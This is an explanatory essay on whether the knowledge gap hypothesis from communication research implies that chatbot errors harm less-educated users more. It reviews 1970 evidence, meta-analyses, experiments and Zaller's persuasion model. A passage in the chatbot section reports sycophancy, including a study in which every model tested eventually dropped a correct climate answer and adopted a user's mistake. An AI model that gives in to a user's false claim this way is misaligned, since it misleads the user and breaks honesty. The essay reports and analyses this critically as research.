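# Does the knowledge gap hypothesis predict that AI errors harm less-educated users more?

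## What does the knowledge gap hypothesis say?

The knowledge gap hypothesis, from the study of mass communication, is that as the media carry more about a topic, people of higher social status learn about it faster than everyone else, so the gap in knowledge widens even though most people may learn something. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) gave the hypothesis its name and standard wording in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. They proposed that when more mass media information enters a society, the gap between its higher-status and lower-status groups "tends to increase rather than decrease". They used education as their indicator of status, as later researchers usually have. "Less-educated" therefore means having fewer years or lower levels of schooling, and implies nothing about intelligence.

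Researchers had seen this pattern before it had a name. In 1950, Shirley Star and Helen Hughes reported on a campaign to teach adults in Cincinnati about the United Nations. They found that it had reached mostly the better educated, the young and men, while less-educated and older people had paid it almost no attention. Researchers tended to describe such results as failed campaigns, but Tichenor and colleagues argued that if publicity regularly widens differences in knowledge, that is a large social effect in its own right.

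Tichenor and colleagues put the hypothesis in two testable forms. The first follows a topic over time and predicts that when the media cover it heavily, better-educated people will gain knowledge of it faster than less-educated people. The second compares topics at a single moment and predicts a higher correlation between education and knowledge for heavily publicised topics than for less publicised ones. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a person's schooling does not help predict what they know.) Tichenor and colleagues stated two assumptions behind both forms. They assumed that people do not forget what they have learned during the period studied, and that extra coverage is still adding to knowledge or has stopped doing so at different levels for different groups.

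### Why the gap should grow

Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons. People with more schooling tend to read and understand better, which helps with a dense report on a satellite or a virus. They also know more to begin with, from school and from earlier news, so they notice a topic when it comes up and can make sense of what is new. They tend to have a wider circle of acquaintances, and so more chances to talk public affairs over with someone. The fourth reason is selection. Better-educated people choose to follow more of this kind of news, and people in general tend to accept and remember whatever fits the beliefs they already hold. (On that last point Tichenor and colleagues were tentative, and thought attitudes might matter as well as education.)

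The fifth reason concerns the media. In the 1960s most science and public affairs news ran in print. Higher-status people read more of it, and editors shaped it to suit those readers. Newspapers also drop a subject once it stops being new, whereas advertisers keep repeating their messages. Tichenor and colleagues thought such repetition helps lower-status people learn.

### The evidence of 1970

Most of their data came from other people's studies. One group of researchers had tracked how news spread of two events in 1964, the resignation of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the scandal around Walter Jenkins, an aide to President Johnson. Better-educated people heard sooner, and the gap in awareness widened over two days, although the researchers had expected such major news to shrink the usual differences.

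The longest run of data came from Gallup, the polling organisation, which asked Americans several times whether men would reach the moon. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* reports, from polling archives at Cornell University, that 15% of the public thought so in 1949. Among the college-educated, the figure was below 20%. By 1965 more than 80% of college-educated people believed it, compared with 38% of people with only a grade-school education. Belief had risen a fair amount in the less-educated group, but the gap had still grown to over 40 percentage points. The correlation between education and belief rose significantly in each interval of five or six years.

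The polls asked about different time horizons. Tichenor and colleagues reported 20 years for 1949, 1959 and 1965 and 50 years for 1954, while Edwards-Levy gives 50 years for 1949 too. The sources agree on 20 years for 1965, when Monmouth University Poll (2015) reports that 59% nationally said yes and 31% said no. People are less likely to say yes to a shorter deadline, so the rise in belief is probably real. How much the gap grew is less certain, because the first and last polls may have used different horizons. No one measured how much space coverage the respondents had seen, so Tichenor and colleagues inferred the effect of the media. They acknowledged that over the sixteen years schools had changed and the college-educated group had come to include a larger share of young people.

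A bigger difficulty is that Tichenor and colleagues assumed, in a footnote, that belief reflected increased knowledge. They applied this to the 1965 poll on whether people would reach the moon within twenty years, which nobody could yet know, and to polls on whether smoking causes cancer. Both beliefs turned out to be right, but a yes in 1965 shows only that a person had accepted a view then in wide circulation, and people accept mistaken views too. In 1969, Edwards-Levy notes, 70% of Americans expected a cure for cancer by 1990. A pollster who scored that belief as knowledge would have classed the doubters as ignorant. The public's guesses were poor even about the moon. In 1957 Americans told Gallup that a landing was 20 years away, and it took 12.

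So the moon polls measured uptake, which is learning and remembering what a source says, whether or not it is true. They did not distinguish accepting media reports from knowing something true, and they do not show whether better-educated people would also have been quicker to doubt a false report.

If coverage widens the gap, taking coverage away should narrow it, and a newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of this. Merrill Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had given an 11-item current events test in a community whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby one where the daily paper still appeared. In the strike community, college-educated people got 4.51 items right on average and high-school-educated people 4.07, a difference of 0.44. Where the paper still appeared, the scores were 5.46 and 4.38, a difference of 1.08. The college group scored 0.95 items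 lower in the strike community than in the other, while the high-school group scored only 0.31 lower.

The contrast was statistically significant, but Samuelson had tested each community only once. The community with a newspaper was smaller, less industrial and better off, and the gap may already have been wider there before the strike. Tichenor and colleagues therefore called their interpretation tentative. They also left out everyone who had not completed high school, because the sample from the non-strike community included only nine such people. So the strike data compare people in the middle of the educational range with those at the top, and exclude those with the least schooling.

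Tichenor and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly in their own experiment. In April 1968, interviewers visited a sample of 600 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul and asked each to read two science articles from regional newspapers. The interviewer then took the article back and asked the reader to recall what was in it. The scientists and other sources quoted in the articles rated each of the reader's statements for accuracy on a seven-point scale, and the reader's score was the number of statements rated above the midpoint. The researchers measured publicity by counting how often the article's topic had made the front page of the four main local dailies in the previous calendar year. They analysed 22 articles on medicine and biology and 21 on social science, with separate results for the first and second article each person read. The correlations between education and understanding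 were as follows.

| Articles | More publicised topics | Less publicised topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology, read first | 0.109 | 0.032 |
| Medicine and biology, read second | 0.264 | 0.165 |
| Social science, read first | 0.278 | 0.228 |
| Social science, read second | 0.282 | 0.117 |

All four comparisons are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the correlations are modest. The highest, 0.282, means that education accounts for about 8% of the variation in what people understood. For the articles read first, Tichenor and colleagues found no significant difference between more and less publicised topics. For those read second, they pointed out that the correlation was significantly above zero for more publicised topics but not for less publicised ones. This is weaker support than it sounds, because one correlation can be significant and another not without the two differing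 significantly from each other. A standard test of the difference, using the published figures, gives a *z* of about 1.2 for social science and 0.7 for medicine and biology, both below the roughly 2 needed for significance.

The relationship was also nonlinear for news about medicine and biology. Publicity made the largest difference to understanding among people with a middle level of education, and less among the most educated. Tichenor and colleagues had expected this from earlier work and attributed it to moderately educated people's very strong interest in health. If they were right, interest in a subject can partly override the effect of schooling.

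The scoring in this experiment had the same limitation as the moon polls. Readers got credit for accurately recalling what the article said, but not for noticing a flaw in it.

### The limits Tichenor and colleagues set

They claimed that more-educated people gain knowledge faster, not that less-educated people stay uninformed or lose knowledge. They limited the claim to public affairs and science news of fairly general appeal, and said that it might not hold for stock prices, society news, sport or gardening, which have their own audiences.

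They also left open whether gaps close. They supposed that the moon walk of July 1969 had convinced nearly everyone that people could reach the moon, but they considered it an exception because editors usually lose interest in a topic before the slower group catches up. Gaps do sometimes close. For example, *Knowledge gap effects in a health information campaign* found that education predicted knowledge before a heart-health campaign but not after it. Because their evidence came largely from print, they also doubted that the hypothesis fully applied to television. Viewing depended less on education than reading did, so they thought television might be a "knowledge leveler" in some areas, and they called for urgent research on the question.

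### Education and the skills behind it

In this argument, education is what researchers call a moderator, a trait that changes how strongly one thing affects another. Here it changes how much people learn from news coverage. If the five reasons are right, education has this effect through things that tend to come with schooling: reading skill, background knowledge, acquaintances who discuss the news, and a habit of following it. These don't always match a person's level of schooling. A machinist who left school at fifteen and has followed spaceflight ever since will probably learn more from an article about rockets than a law graduate who has never followed it.

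Expertise and reading ability usually go together with education, but a researcher who measures either one has not measured education, and the result may not hold for it. The effect of schooling could also shrink when a medium requires less of those skills.

### Chatbots and their errors

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. A chatbot combines such a model with a chat window and other software, such as filters for harmful content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

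An AI error is a wrong, outdated or misleading answer that a chatbot presents as fact. Such inaccurate output is usually called "hallucination". Before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the chatbots, disputed parts of NPR's findings. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) also got misinformation from several models when they asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing on them.

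Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user when it should correct them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral question correctly, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes research, presented by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, in which researchers got correct climate answers from fifteen models and then kept disagreeing. Every model eventually adopted the user's mistake. The 1970 account doesn't cover this kind of error, because a newspaper prints the same story for all its readers, while here the mistake starts with the person asking.

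Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. Someone short of time may copy an answer from a chatbot they do not much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad.

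That person resembles the ideal reader of 1970, who learned a lot from sources that were mostly right. When the source is wrong, someone who learns quickly might absorb the mistake quickly, or might be better able to notice it. So does the reasoning behind the knowledge gap hypothesis show that a chatbot's wrong, flattering or manipulative answers harm people with less schooling more?

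## How well has the hypothesis held up, and by what route does education act?

Researchers have repeatedly found that people with more schooling know more about what is in the news. The knowledge gap hypothesis also predicts that this difference grows as coverage increases, but the evidence for that is less settled. To extend the hypothesis from newspapers to chatbots, we also need to know why education matters. Better-educated people may read more, or they may learn more from what they read.

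### The two meta-analyses

Two teams have combined the results of many of these studies in meta-analyses. According to the blog post *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), Hwang and Jeong's 2009 meta-analysis combined 71 effect sizes (here, measures of how strongly education and knowledge are related) from 46 studies and found a consistent, moderate correlation. But the gap did not grow over time, and it was no larger when publicity increased. Hwang and Jeong concluded that this "does not offer strong support" for the hypothesis.

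Ten years later, Lind and Boomgaarden (2019) reviewed the literature published between 1966 and 2018 in *What we do and don’t know*. They too found that better-educated people know more, regardless of country, but only on politically uncontested topics. Contrary to the earlier finding, they concluded that more mass media information widened the gap. Television roughly preserved it, while print and especially online media appeared to increase it.

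The later review covered almost a decade of additional research, which probably included more work on online news. If online news widens gaps the most, that could explain part of the disagreement. The kind of study available to both teams is another likely reason. Showing that coverage widens a gap requires measuring coverage, and few researchers had done so, as Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen (2006) pointed out in *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*. Most had asked people how much news they followed and then checked whether education mattered more among heavy users. Pooling such studies means comparing topics that also differ in difficulty, interest and quiz wording.

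The type of question seems to matter. Hwang and Jeong found a smaller gap on "belief-type" measures, which apparently meant asking people to list arguments and counting them regardless of quality. The blog post took this to mean that status matters more when people have to be accurate. That may be right, but the gap was also larger on awareness questions, where any answer seems to have counted as knowledge.

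A person can also know more than others without learning faster. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis in educational psychology, combined 8,776 effect sizes on what people know about a subject before and after learning about it. Prior knowledge correlated at 0.534 with later knowledge, but at −0.059 with the amount gained. People who started ahead usually finished ahead, but on average they gained no more than others. This result concerns knowledge of a subject, not schooling, but it casts some doubt on the claim that people who already know more will pick up more, one of the five reasons Tichenor and colleagues gave for the hypothesis in 1970. It also means that a single survey taken after a burst of news can find a large gap that existed before the news.

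### A test that measured coverage

Jerit and colleagues did measure coverage. They took 41 American surveys from 1992 to 2003, with 45,365 respondents in all. Each survey asked about a recent development, such as a Senate vote or a drug warning. They counted the stories containing the right answer on the Associated Press newswire, in USA Today and on the CBS Evening News in the six weeks before each survey.

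Jerit and colleagues could compare the same people's answers to several questions on two subjects, one of which was the 1998 settlement between American tobacco companies and the states. The Associated Press ran 28 stories about the billions of dollars the companies would pay, and only 4 about whether individuals could still sue them. They estimated that a typical person had a 23% chance of answering correctly about the right to sue, whether that person had stopped at a high-school diploma or studied beyond college. On the payments, the chance was 65% with a high-school diploma and 77% with study beyond college. The same respondents answered both questions, so the education gap can't have differed because the questions went to different people, although one question may have been easier.

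The pattern held across all 41 surveys. On the seven least covered issues the average gap between the education groups was 2 percentage points, and on the seven most covered it was 20. Jerit and colleagues then adjusted for the difficulty of each question and for respondents' income, age, sex, race and interest in the issue. They estimated these chances of a correct answer for otherwise typical people:

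| Where they counted stories | Amount of coverage | High-school diploma | Schooling beyond college | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | Lowest | 22% | 29% | 7 |
| Newswire | Highest | 57% | 78% | 21 |
| Newspaper | Lowest | 24% | 32% | 8 |
| Newspaper | Highest | 48% | 69% | 21 |
| Television | Lowest | 25% | 36% | 11 |
| Television | Highest | 46% | 60% | 14 |

Everyone learned from heavier coverage, and on the newswire measure the gap between better- and less-educated people tripled. The advantage also grew in terms of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The better-educated person's odds were about 1.4 times the less-educated person's at the lowest level of coverage and about 2.7 times at the highest. This suggests that the gap on obscure topics was not small only because hardly anyone could answer.

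This supports the prediction more strongly than anything Tichenor and colleagues had in 1970. But the evidence is still observational, since editors decide what to cover and may favour stories that appeal to educated readers. Jerit and colleagues found that neither partisan issues nor presidential initiatives got more coverage than other issues.

### Medium, motivation and ceilings

In the table, newspaper coverage widened the gap much more than television coverage did. The increase for television, from 11 to 14 points, was not statistically significant. Jerit and colleagues suggested that print is more demanding to follow. USA Today was more likely than CBS to cover an issue's history and consequences, which journalists usually consider a sign of quality, but less-educated people seemed to have the most trouble with that material.

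Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019), in *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality*, got a different result for newspapers in the Netherlands. They surveyed 6,386 people up to three times between February and June 2015. They first asked how often each person used particular news programmes, newspapers and news websites. Later, they asked about facts that had only just come out, such as which government-owned bank was in trouble over its directors' bonuses. Hardly anyone could have known these facts when the study began, so a correct answer probably reflected recent learning.

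Boukes and Vliegenthart found that reading newspapers and visiting news websites helped people at every level of education about equally. Television news helped less-educated people slightly more, and among heavy viewers the gap nearly closed. The television effect was small. Its *p*-value, the probability of getting a result at least that large if there were no real effect, was 0.024 in the main analysis. It rose to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, when they used a method better suited to lopsided data on reading habits. An earlier replication, *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects*, also found only mixed support for the idea that the pattern depends on the medium.

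The American and Dutch results on newspapers may be compatible. Jerit and colleagues measured how much newspapers printed about an issue, while Boukes and Vliegenthart asked people how often they read newspapers. If better-educated people read newspapers more often, heavier print coverage will widen the gap even if everyone learns the same amount from each article. Better-educated people in the Dutch sample did read newspapers more often, although the correlation was only 0.14. Jerit and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by adjusting for how closely people said they followed each issue and, in 11 surveys, for their main source of news. The pattern remained, but these adjustments are rough, because someone who follows an issue "fairly closely" may have read one article about it or twenty.

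In a Dutch survey, Boukes and Vliegenthart found that better-educated people gained slightly more knowledge from one round to the next, even after adjusting for how much news they followed. Something besides reading habits that goes with schooling must have contributed, perhaps closer attention or sources the survey did not ask about.

Education may act through motivation. Ettema and Kline argued in 1977 that researchers had been too quick to explain knowledge gaps by a lack of skill. On their account, people learn what they have a reason to learn, so gaps open between motivated and unmotivated people, and education matters to the extent that it goes with motivation. Kwak's 1999 study of an election campaign combined the two explanations and found that education made less difference to knowledge among people who were strongly involved in the campaign. Tichenor and colleagues had suggested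 much the same about interest in medical news.

Motivation should matter more as people have more media to choose from. *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy* describes how American viewers with three to five channels could, at certain hours, only watch the news or turn the television off. Cable and the internet then offered entertainment at any hour, and more news for anyone who wanted it. The gap between the best and least informed was larger among people with cable or internet access than among people without, though this comparison did not group people by schooling. In the Netherlands, Merten, Metoui and colleagues, in *News Won’t Find Me*, combined surveys with tracking data from 413 people and found that those more interested in politics saw more news on Facebook, despite hopes that social media would bring news to people who weren't looking for it.

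Ettema and Kline also noted that a gap can shrink because of a ceiling, either because the better-educated have nothing left to learn or because the quiz is too easy to measure what else they have learned. A question about West Nile virus in the American surveys is a likely example. The Associated Press had run 33 stories about the virus, and about 90% of respondents knew how it spreads. The education gap on that question was 7 points, compared with 33 points on a question about stem cell research, which was also heavily covered. With so many people answering correctly, there was little room for a gap, even if the better-educated knew more about the virus.

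### Selection or processing?

These findings concern two ways education can affect knowledge, through selection (what people choose to read or ask) and processing (what they take from it). If knowledge gaps came only from selection, two people who got the same answer from a chatbot should learn equally much from it, whatever their schooling. If processing matters too, their education would still affect what they learn from that answer.

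To separate the two, Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, linked web-tracking data on what people read online to surveys of 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany. The data came from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the topic was new to everyone and heavily covered. Less-educated participants read less online news overall and less about COVID-19. They also knew less about the origin of the virus, though not about its severity. Yet they learned more than better-educated participants from the COVID-19 news they did read. Wirz and colleagues concluded that knowledge gaps come mainly from differences in which news people choose to read.

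Tracking what people read is more accurate than asking them how much news they follow, because people misremember. But Wirz and colleagues did not control who read what. A less-educated person who read a lot about the virus in early 2020 may have been unusually interested or worried, and might have learned quickly from any source. Better-educated people may have already got the same facts from television or colleagues, which a record of web pages misses, and so learned little from each further article. Either possibility would make less-educated readers look like faster learners than they were.

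The lack of an education gap in knowledge of the disease's severity may also depend on what the researchers asked. Gerosa, Gui and colleagues (2021) asked Americans in April 2020 about more practical matters, such as incubation time and common symptoms, and found that those with more education knew more. The seriousness of the disease was hard to miss by then, but people had to come across details like the incubation time and remember them.

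An experiment can deal with the problem of who chooses to read. Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, ran one in Germany on three policy topics: child support, the energy transition and the legalisation of cannabis. They randomly assigned participants to receive verbal encouragement to look up the topic online, financial encouragement, or none, and tracked everyone's browsing. Participants had answered a survey about their background and views four months before the first topic, and took a knowledge test at the end, according to the University of Konstanz's project description, *Inequities in Online Information Seeking*. There were 791 participants in *Self-directed online information search can affect policy attitudes* (2025), which appears to report on the same experiment.

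Not everyone who is encouraged to search does so, so Ulloa and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. An intention-to-treat estimate compares everyone who got the encouragement with everyone who did not, whether or not they searched. A local average treatment effect is the effect of searching on people who searched only because of the encouragement. In the simplest case, researchers calculate it by dividing the intention-to-treat estimate by the increase in the share of people who searched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raised test scores by 3 percentage points on average and the share of people who searched by 30 points. Searching would then have raised the scores of those extra searchers by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points. This calculation is valid only if the encouragement affected knowledge solely through searching.

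The encouragements evened out how much people with different levels of education searched, but not how much they learned. Gains were concentrated among participants who had more education, or who already had more civic knowledge. Ulloa and colleagues described this as "some support" for the knowledge gap hypothesis. It also counts against a strong version of Ettema and Kline's argument. If less-educated people lacked only a reason to look, giving them one should have brought their gains level. (A person who searches for money may still not care much about the answer, so motivation isn't out of the picture.)

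Some of what looks like better processing here may be better choice of pages. The experiment made people about equally likely to search, but it left them free to click on whatever they liked. When Ulloa and colleagues explored, after the fact, how people had searched, the participants who gained most seemed to be better at navigating the search results. Deciding which result to open is a form of selection, though on a smaller scale than deciding whether to look up child support in the first place.

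That partly reconciles the two studies. In the Swiss and German tracking data, people were reading news articles, in which a journalist had already selected and ordered the facts. In the experiment, they had to think of search terms, choose among the results and piece together an answer. Less-educated people might learn well from a finished article but still have trouble finding a good one.

The participants and topics also differed. Less-educated participants in the tracking study chose to read about COVID-19, while many in the experiment searched because someone had asked or paid them to. Everyone began knowing almost nothing about COVID-19, whereas a proposal to change child support makes more sense to someone who already knows how the existing benefits work. The studies also measured different outcomes, with Wirz and colleagues testing knowledge of a disease's origin and severity and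 Ulloa and colleagues testing knowledge of particular policies. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against one another, but the difference in task has the most direct support because it fits Ulloa and colleagues' browsing data.

Other experiments suggest that choice of material does not fully explain the gap. In 1968, Tichenor and colleagues gave people articles to read, so nobody could choose an easier one, and education still correlated weakly with understanding. *The Widening Information Gap between High and Low Education Groups*, a 2008 dissertation from Indiana University, recorded which stories participants chose to read in a newspaper or online. The more- and less-educated groups chose a similar mix of public affairs and entertainment, but the more-educated group learned more, particularly about public affairs, and the difference in understanding was greatest online. In *Knowledge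 acquisition gaps*, Yang and Grabe reported an experiment with 123 South Koreans. Highly educated participants understood the news equally well in either format, while less-educated participants learned more from a newspaper than from an online source.

These last two experiments are similar enough that they may share participants, so treating them as independent confirmation would be unwise. The dissertation also compared people with some postgraduate education to people who had at most finished high school. Leaving out everyone in between makes the gap look larger than it would in the general population. Boukes and Vliegenthart, who studied people's everyday habits in a much bigger sample, found no sign that less-educated people learn less from news websites. Processing differences seem to exist, but they appear most clearly when researchers compare the extremes or when the material takes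 some work to find and follow.

*Connecting Social Media Use With Education- and Race-Based Gaps* (Yang, Brossard and colleagues, 2025) used three American opinion surveys on disputed science issues to measure both factual knowledge and perceived knowledge, which is how much people think they know. With heavier use of social media, less-educated people were less likely than better-educated people to gain factual knowledge but more likely to gain perceived knowledge. This suggests that people can come away from a source feeling better informed without having learned much. The surveys can't show whether the two groups saw different posts or took different things from the same ones, so they don't settle whether education acts through selection or processing.

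The Konstanz project may be able to distinguish difficulty choosing a source from difficulty understanding it. Some participants used a search engine powered by a large language model, and the researchers collected their chat logs. Because such a tool writes a single answer, people have to do little choosing among results. If less-educated participants learned as much as everyone else with it, their difficulty with ordinary search would lie mainly in finding good pages. If they still learned less, the difficulty would lie more in asking the right question or understanding the reply.

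## What must be added to get from learning less to being harmed more?

Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, makes the most direct attempt to apply the reasoning of 1970 to chatbots. Morisco recounts that researchers first asked who learned from the news and later, under the name of the digital divide, who had computers and the internet and what they did with them. Access matters less now that almost anyone can use a chatbot, and because the chatbot writes the answer, the user's work shifts from finding information to judging it. Morisco then supposes that better-educated people will question a chatbot's answers more often, while less-educated people will rely on them more directly.

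Morisco acknowledges that no data support that last step. The paper is conceptual, and it leaves aside prior knowledge and digital skills, which might explain any difference just as well. Morisco gives the example of universities, where nearly all students have similar access to computers, but knowledge of IT security still varies because some disciplines teach it and others barely mention it. Two graduates with equally long schooling could therefore differ greatly in how well they judge an AI answer about passwords. Yet Morisco treats judging AI answers as a general skill that applies in any field. If it depends mostly on knowing the subject, years of schooling will only roughly predict who has it.

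Morisco is also predicting a difference in habits, such as doubting an answer, comparing it with other sources and remembering that the system has limits. A user can have all these habits and still let the one wrong answer in ten go by. And a wrong answer that gets past someone may cost them nothing. To reach the conclusion that AI errors harm less-educated users more, the argument needs roughly these premises:

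1. Less-educated people know less about the subjects on which chatbots make mistakes.
2. The knowledge and skills that come with schooling help people catch wrong answers as well as take in right ones.
3. Less-educated users have no other protection that makes up the difference, such as a habit of asking someone else.
4. They don't meet so many fewer errors that the difference in catching them stops mattering.
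5. An error that gets past them doesn't cost them much less than it would cost someone else.

Research on knowledge gaps is directly relevant only to the claim that less-educated people know less, which both meta-analyses support, at least for uncontested topics. Their findings differ on whether coverage widens the gap, but the argument about harm doesn't need it to widen. To catch a wrong answer, a person must already know something that conflicts with it, or know how to check. How fast they have been learning doesn't matter, and Simonsmeier and colleagues found that people who know more don't necessarily learn faster. So less-educated users could be worse at catching errors even if the knowledge gap hypothesis were false.

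### Learning less also means learning fewer errors

On its own, the knowledge gap hypothesis implies the opposite of what Morisco expects. It holds that more-educated people take up information faster, and people take up false statements as well as true ones, so more-educated users would also take up an AI's errors faster.

Suppose two people read the same 100 statements, 90 true and 10 false, and neither can tell which are which. If one remembers 60% of the statements and the other 40%, the better learner remembers 54 true statements and 6 false ones, while the poorer learner remembers 36 true and 4 false. A tenth of what each remembers is false, but the better learner remembers more false statements.

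Catching errors can reverse this if the better learner catches enough of them. When the poorer learner catches none, the better learner has to reject a third of the falsehoods they would otherwise have remembered to get down to the same 4 as the poorer learner. The poorer learner holds more false beliefs only if the better learner rejects more than that. The poorer learner is still worse informed, having missed 18 truths that the other person learned, but that loss comes from learning too little and would be there even if the source had made no mistakes.

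People who never see a message are safe from anything false in it, but they may be the ones it would have affected most. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen, 2025) reports six survey experiments that randomly assigned some participants to read either propaganda or other news and let others choose. The choices showed how many people would read propaganda voluntarily, which let Shen estimate its effect separately on them and on those who would avoid it. Reading propaganda raised support for the regime more among the avoiders, though Shen had predicted that they would resist. Shen did not compare levels of education, and the willing readers may have been less affected simply because they already agreed with the regime.

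### Receiving a message and accepting it

Social scientists have a standard model for traits that make people both easier to reach and harder to convince. The psychologist William McGuire worked on it in the 1960s, and the political scientist John Zaller built a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, around a version of it. The core of the model is a multiplication:

chance of being persuaded = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

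Zaller called his version receive-accept-sample. "Sample" refers to how people answer survey questions by drawing on whatever comes to mind. According to the summary in *John Zaller's RAS Model*, receiving a message means both coming across it and understanding it. People who are more politically aware, meaning roughly that they follow politics and know about it, receive more messages but are also better at rejecting those that clash with their values. Awareness usually goes with education, but they are not the same thing.

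Because awareness raises one chance and lowers the other, people with moderate awareness can be the easiest to persuade. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this for a message that conflicts with people's values.

| Awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of being persuaded | Chance of being persuaded if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
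| Middle | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

People with low awareness accept most of the messages they receive but receive few, while highly aware people receive nearly all of them and reject most. As a result, the two groups are almost equally hard to persuade. The political scientist Philip Converse had used this idea in 1962 to explain why moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to win over in a campaign, and Zaller developed that account further in *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990). There is some evidence of the same pattern in how people respond to the news. Michael MacKuen's *Exposure to Information, Belief Integration, and Individual Responsiveness to Agenda Change* (1984) found that better-educated people responded more to changes in the media's political agenda between 1964 and 1980. MacKuen also tested the idea that involvement in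 politics exposes people to more information but makes them less receptive to it, and described the results as only suggestive.

A chatbot user has asked for the answer and has it on the screen, so any user's chance of receiving it is close to 1. Whether the answer persuades them then depends on whether they accept it. As the last column of the table shows, the chance of persuasion rises only from 0.27 to 0.30 for a highly aware person, but from 0.28 to 0.70 for a person with low awareness. On these assumptions, chatbots would harm the least aware people most, because missing the message had been their main protection. Similarly, according to Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of old graduate-student notes on Zaller's book, the least aware voters are the easiest to influence in presidential elections, where messages are so intense that they reach nearly everyone. In contested elections to the House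 of Representatives, where messages are less intense, moderately aware voters are the easiest to influence.

This is probably the best theoretical case for the worry about less-educated users, but it depends on several assumptions that may not hold, including that everyone understands the answer. People are more likely to misread a page about drug interactions than a single line giving a closing date. If people with low awareness took in only 80% of answers and everyone else took in all of them, the low-awareness group's chance of being persuaded would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the middle group would again be the most persuadable. But chatbot users can rely on an answer without understanding it, which a model of how people form political opinions doesn't account for. Someone can paste a paragraph they don't follow into a job application, and any mistake in it will still count against them.

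In Zaller's model, people reject a message because it conflicts with their values or party loyalties, not because it is false, and only if they know enough to see the conflict. Politically aware people are therefore good at rejecting the other side's claims, including the true ones, and ready to accept their own side's. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) reports a 2008 survey of registered American voters in which the best-informed people held the most consistently left-wing or right-wing views, on issues as unrelated as abortion, taxes and the war in Iraq. These people were the best able to argue against their party's line, but few seemed to do so. Zaller conceded that they might have reasoned their way to the same views independently, which a single survey can't rule out.

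Few people have a political position on how long cooked rice keeps. If a chatbot gets it wrong, knowing something about food safety protects the user. Applying Zaller's model to this kind of error means replacing values, and the awareness to apply them, with knowledge of the subject. That substitution is reasonable, but it is a new claim that evidence for the political version doesn't automatically support.

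The political version has had trouble of its own. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. Interviewers had questioned 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. The half of the model about receiving messages did well. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties and their leaders stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. (That gap did not grow significantly during the campaign, although the knowledge gap hypothesis would lead one to expect it to if awareness works as education does.)

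The half of the model about accepting messages was poorly supported. Dobrzynska and Blais looked only at voters who had received the parties' messages, and found that awareness did not strengthen the link between these voters' existing leanings and their opinion of the agreement. Among those inclined against free trade, the estimated probability of supporting the agreement fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware, whereas the model predicts a larger shift among the most aware. Dobrzynska and Blais noted that Paul Goren had reached broadly similar conclusions from thirteen other cases.

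One election doesn't refute the model. Its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and awareness should matter less when a message is both. Free trade was debated intensely but was also new and technical, so Dobrzynska and Blais expected awareness to matter considerably. They also complained that such conditions make it too easy to explain away any result afterwards. In 2012 Zaller still thought the core of the model worked well if applied properly, though he believed his book had exaggerated how much of public opinion it covered. With chatbots, nearly everyone receives the answer, so the well-supported half of the model, about who receives a message, hardly matters, and the argument has to rest on the other half, about who accepts it.

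People also hear more sides in a campaign than in a chat. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) uses a model in which a person can hear two opposing messages at once, as voters usually do. A chatbot user gets one answer, and hears another only by looking elsewhere or mentioning the first to someone who knows better. Better-educated people may get a second opinion more often, if they have the wider circle of acquaintances that Tichenor and colleagues described. But this will vary with the subject, since a cleaner whose sister is a nurse may be better placed to check a medical answer than a historian who lives alone.

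### How hard the error is to spot

Even if schooling does help people catch errors, it can't help equally with all of them. Some mistakes are so glaring that almost anyone would notice, and others so well hidden that almost nobody would. A simple formula shows how this affects the gap between two users:

chance of catching an error = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

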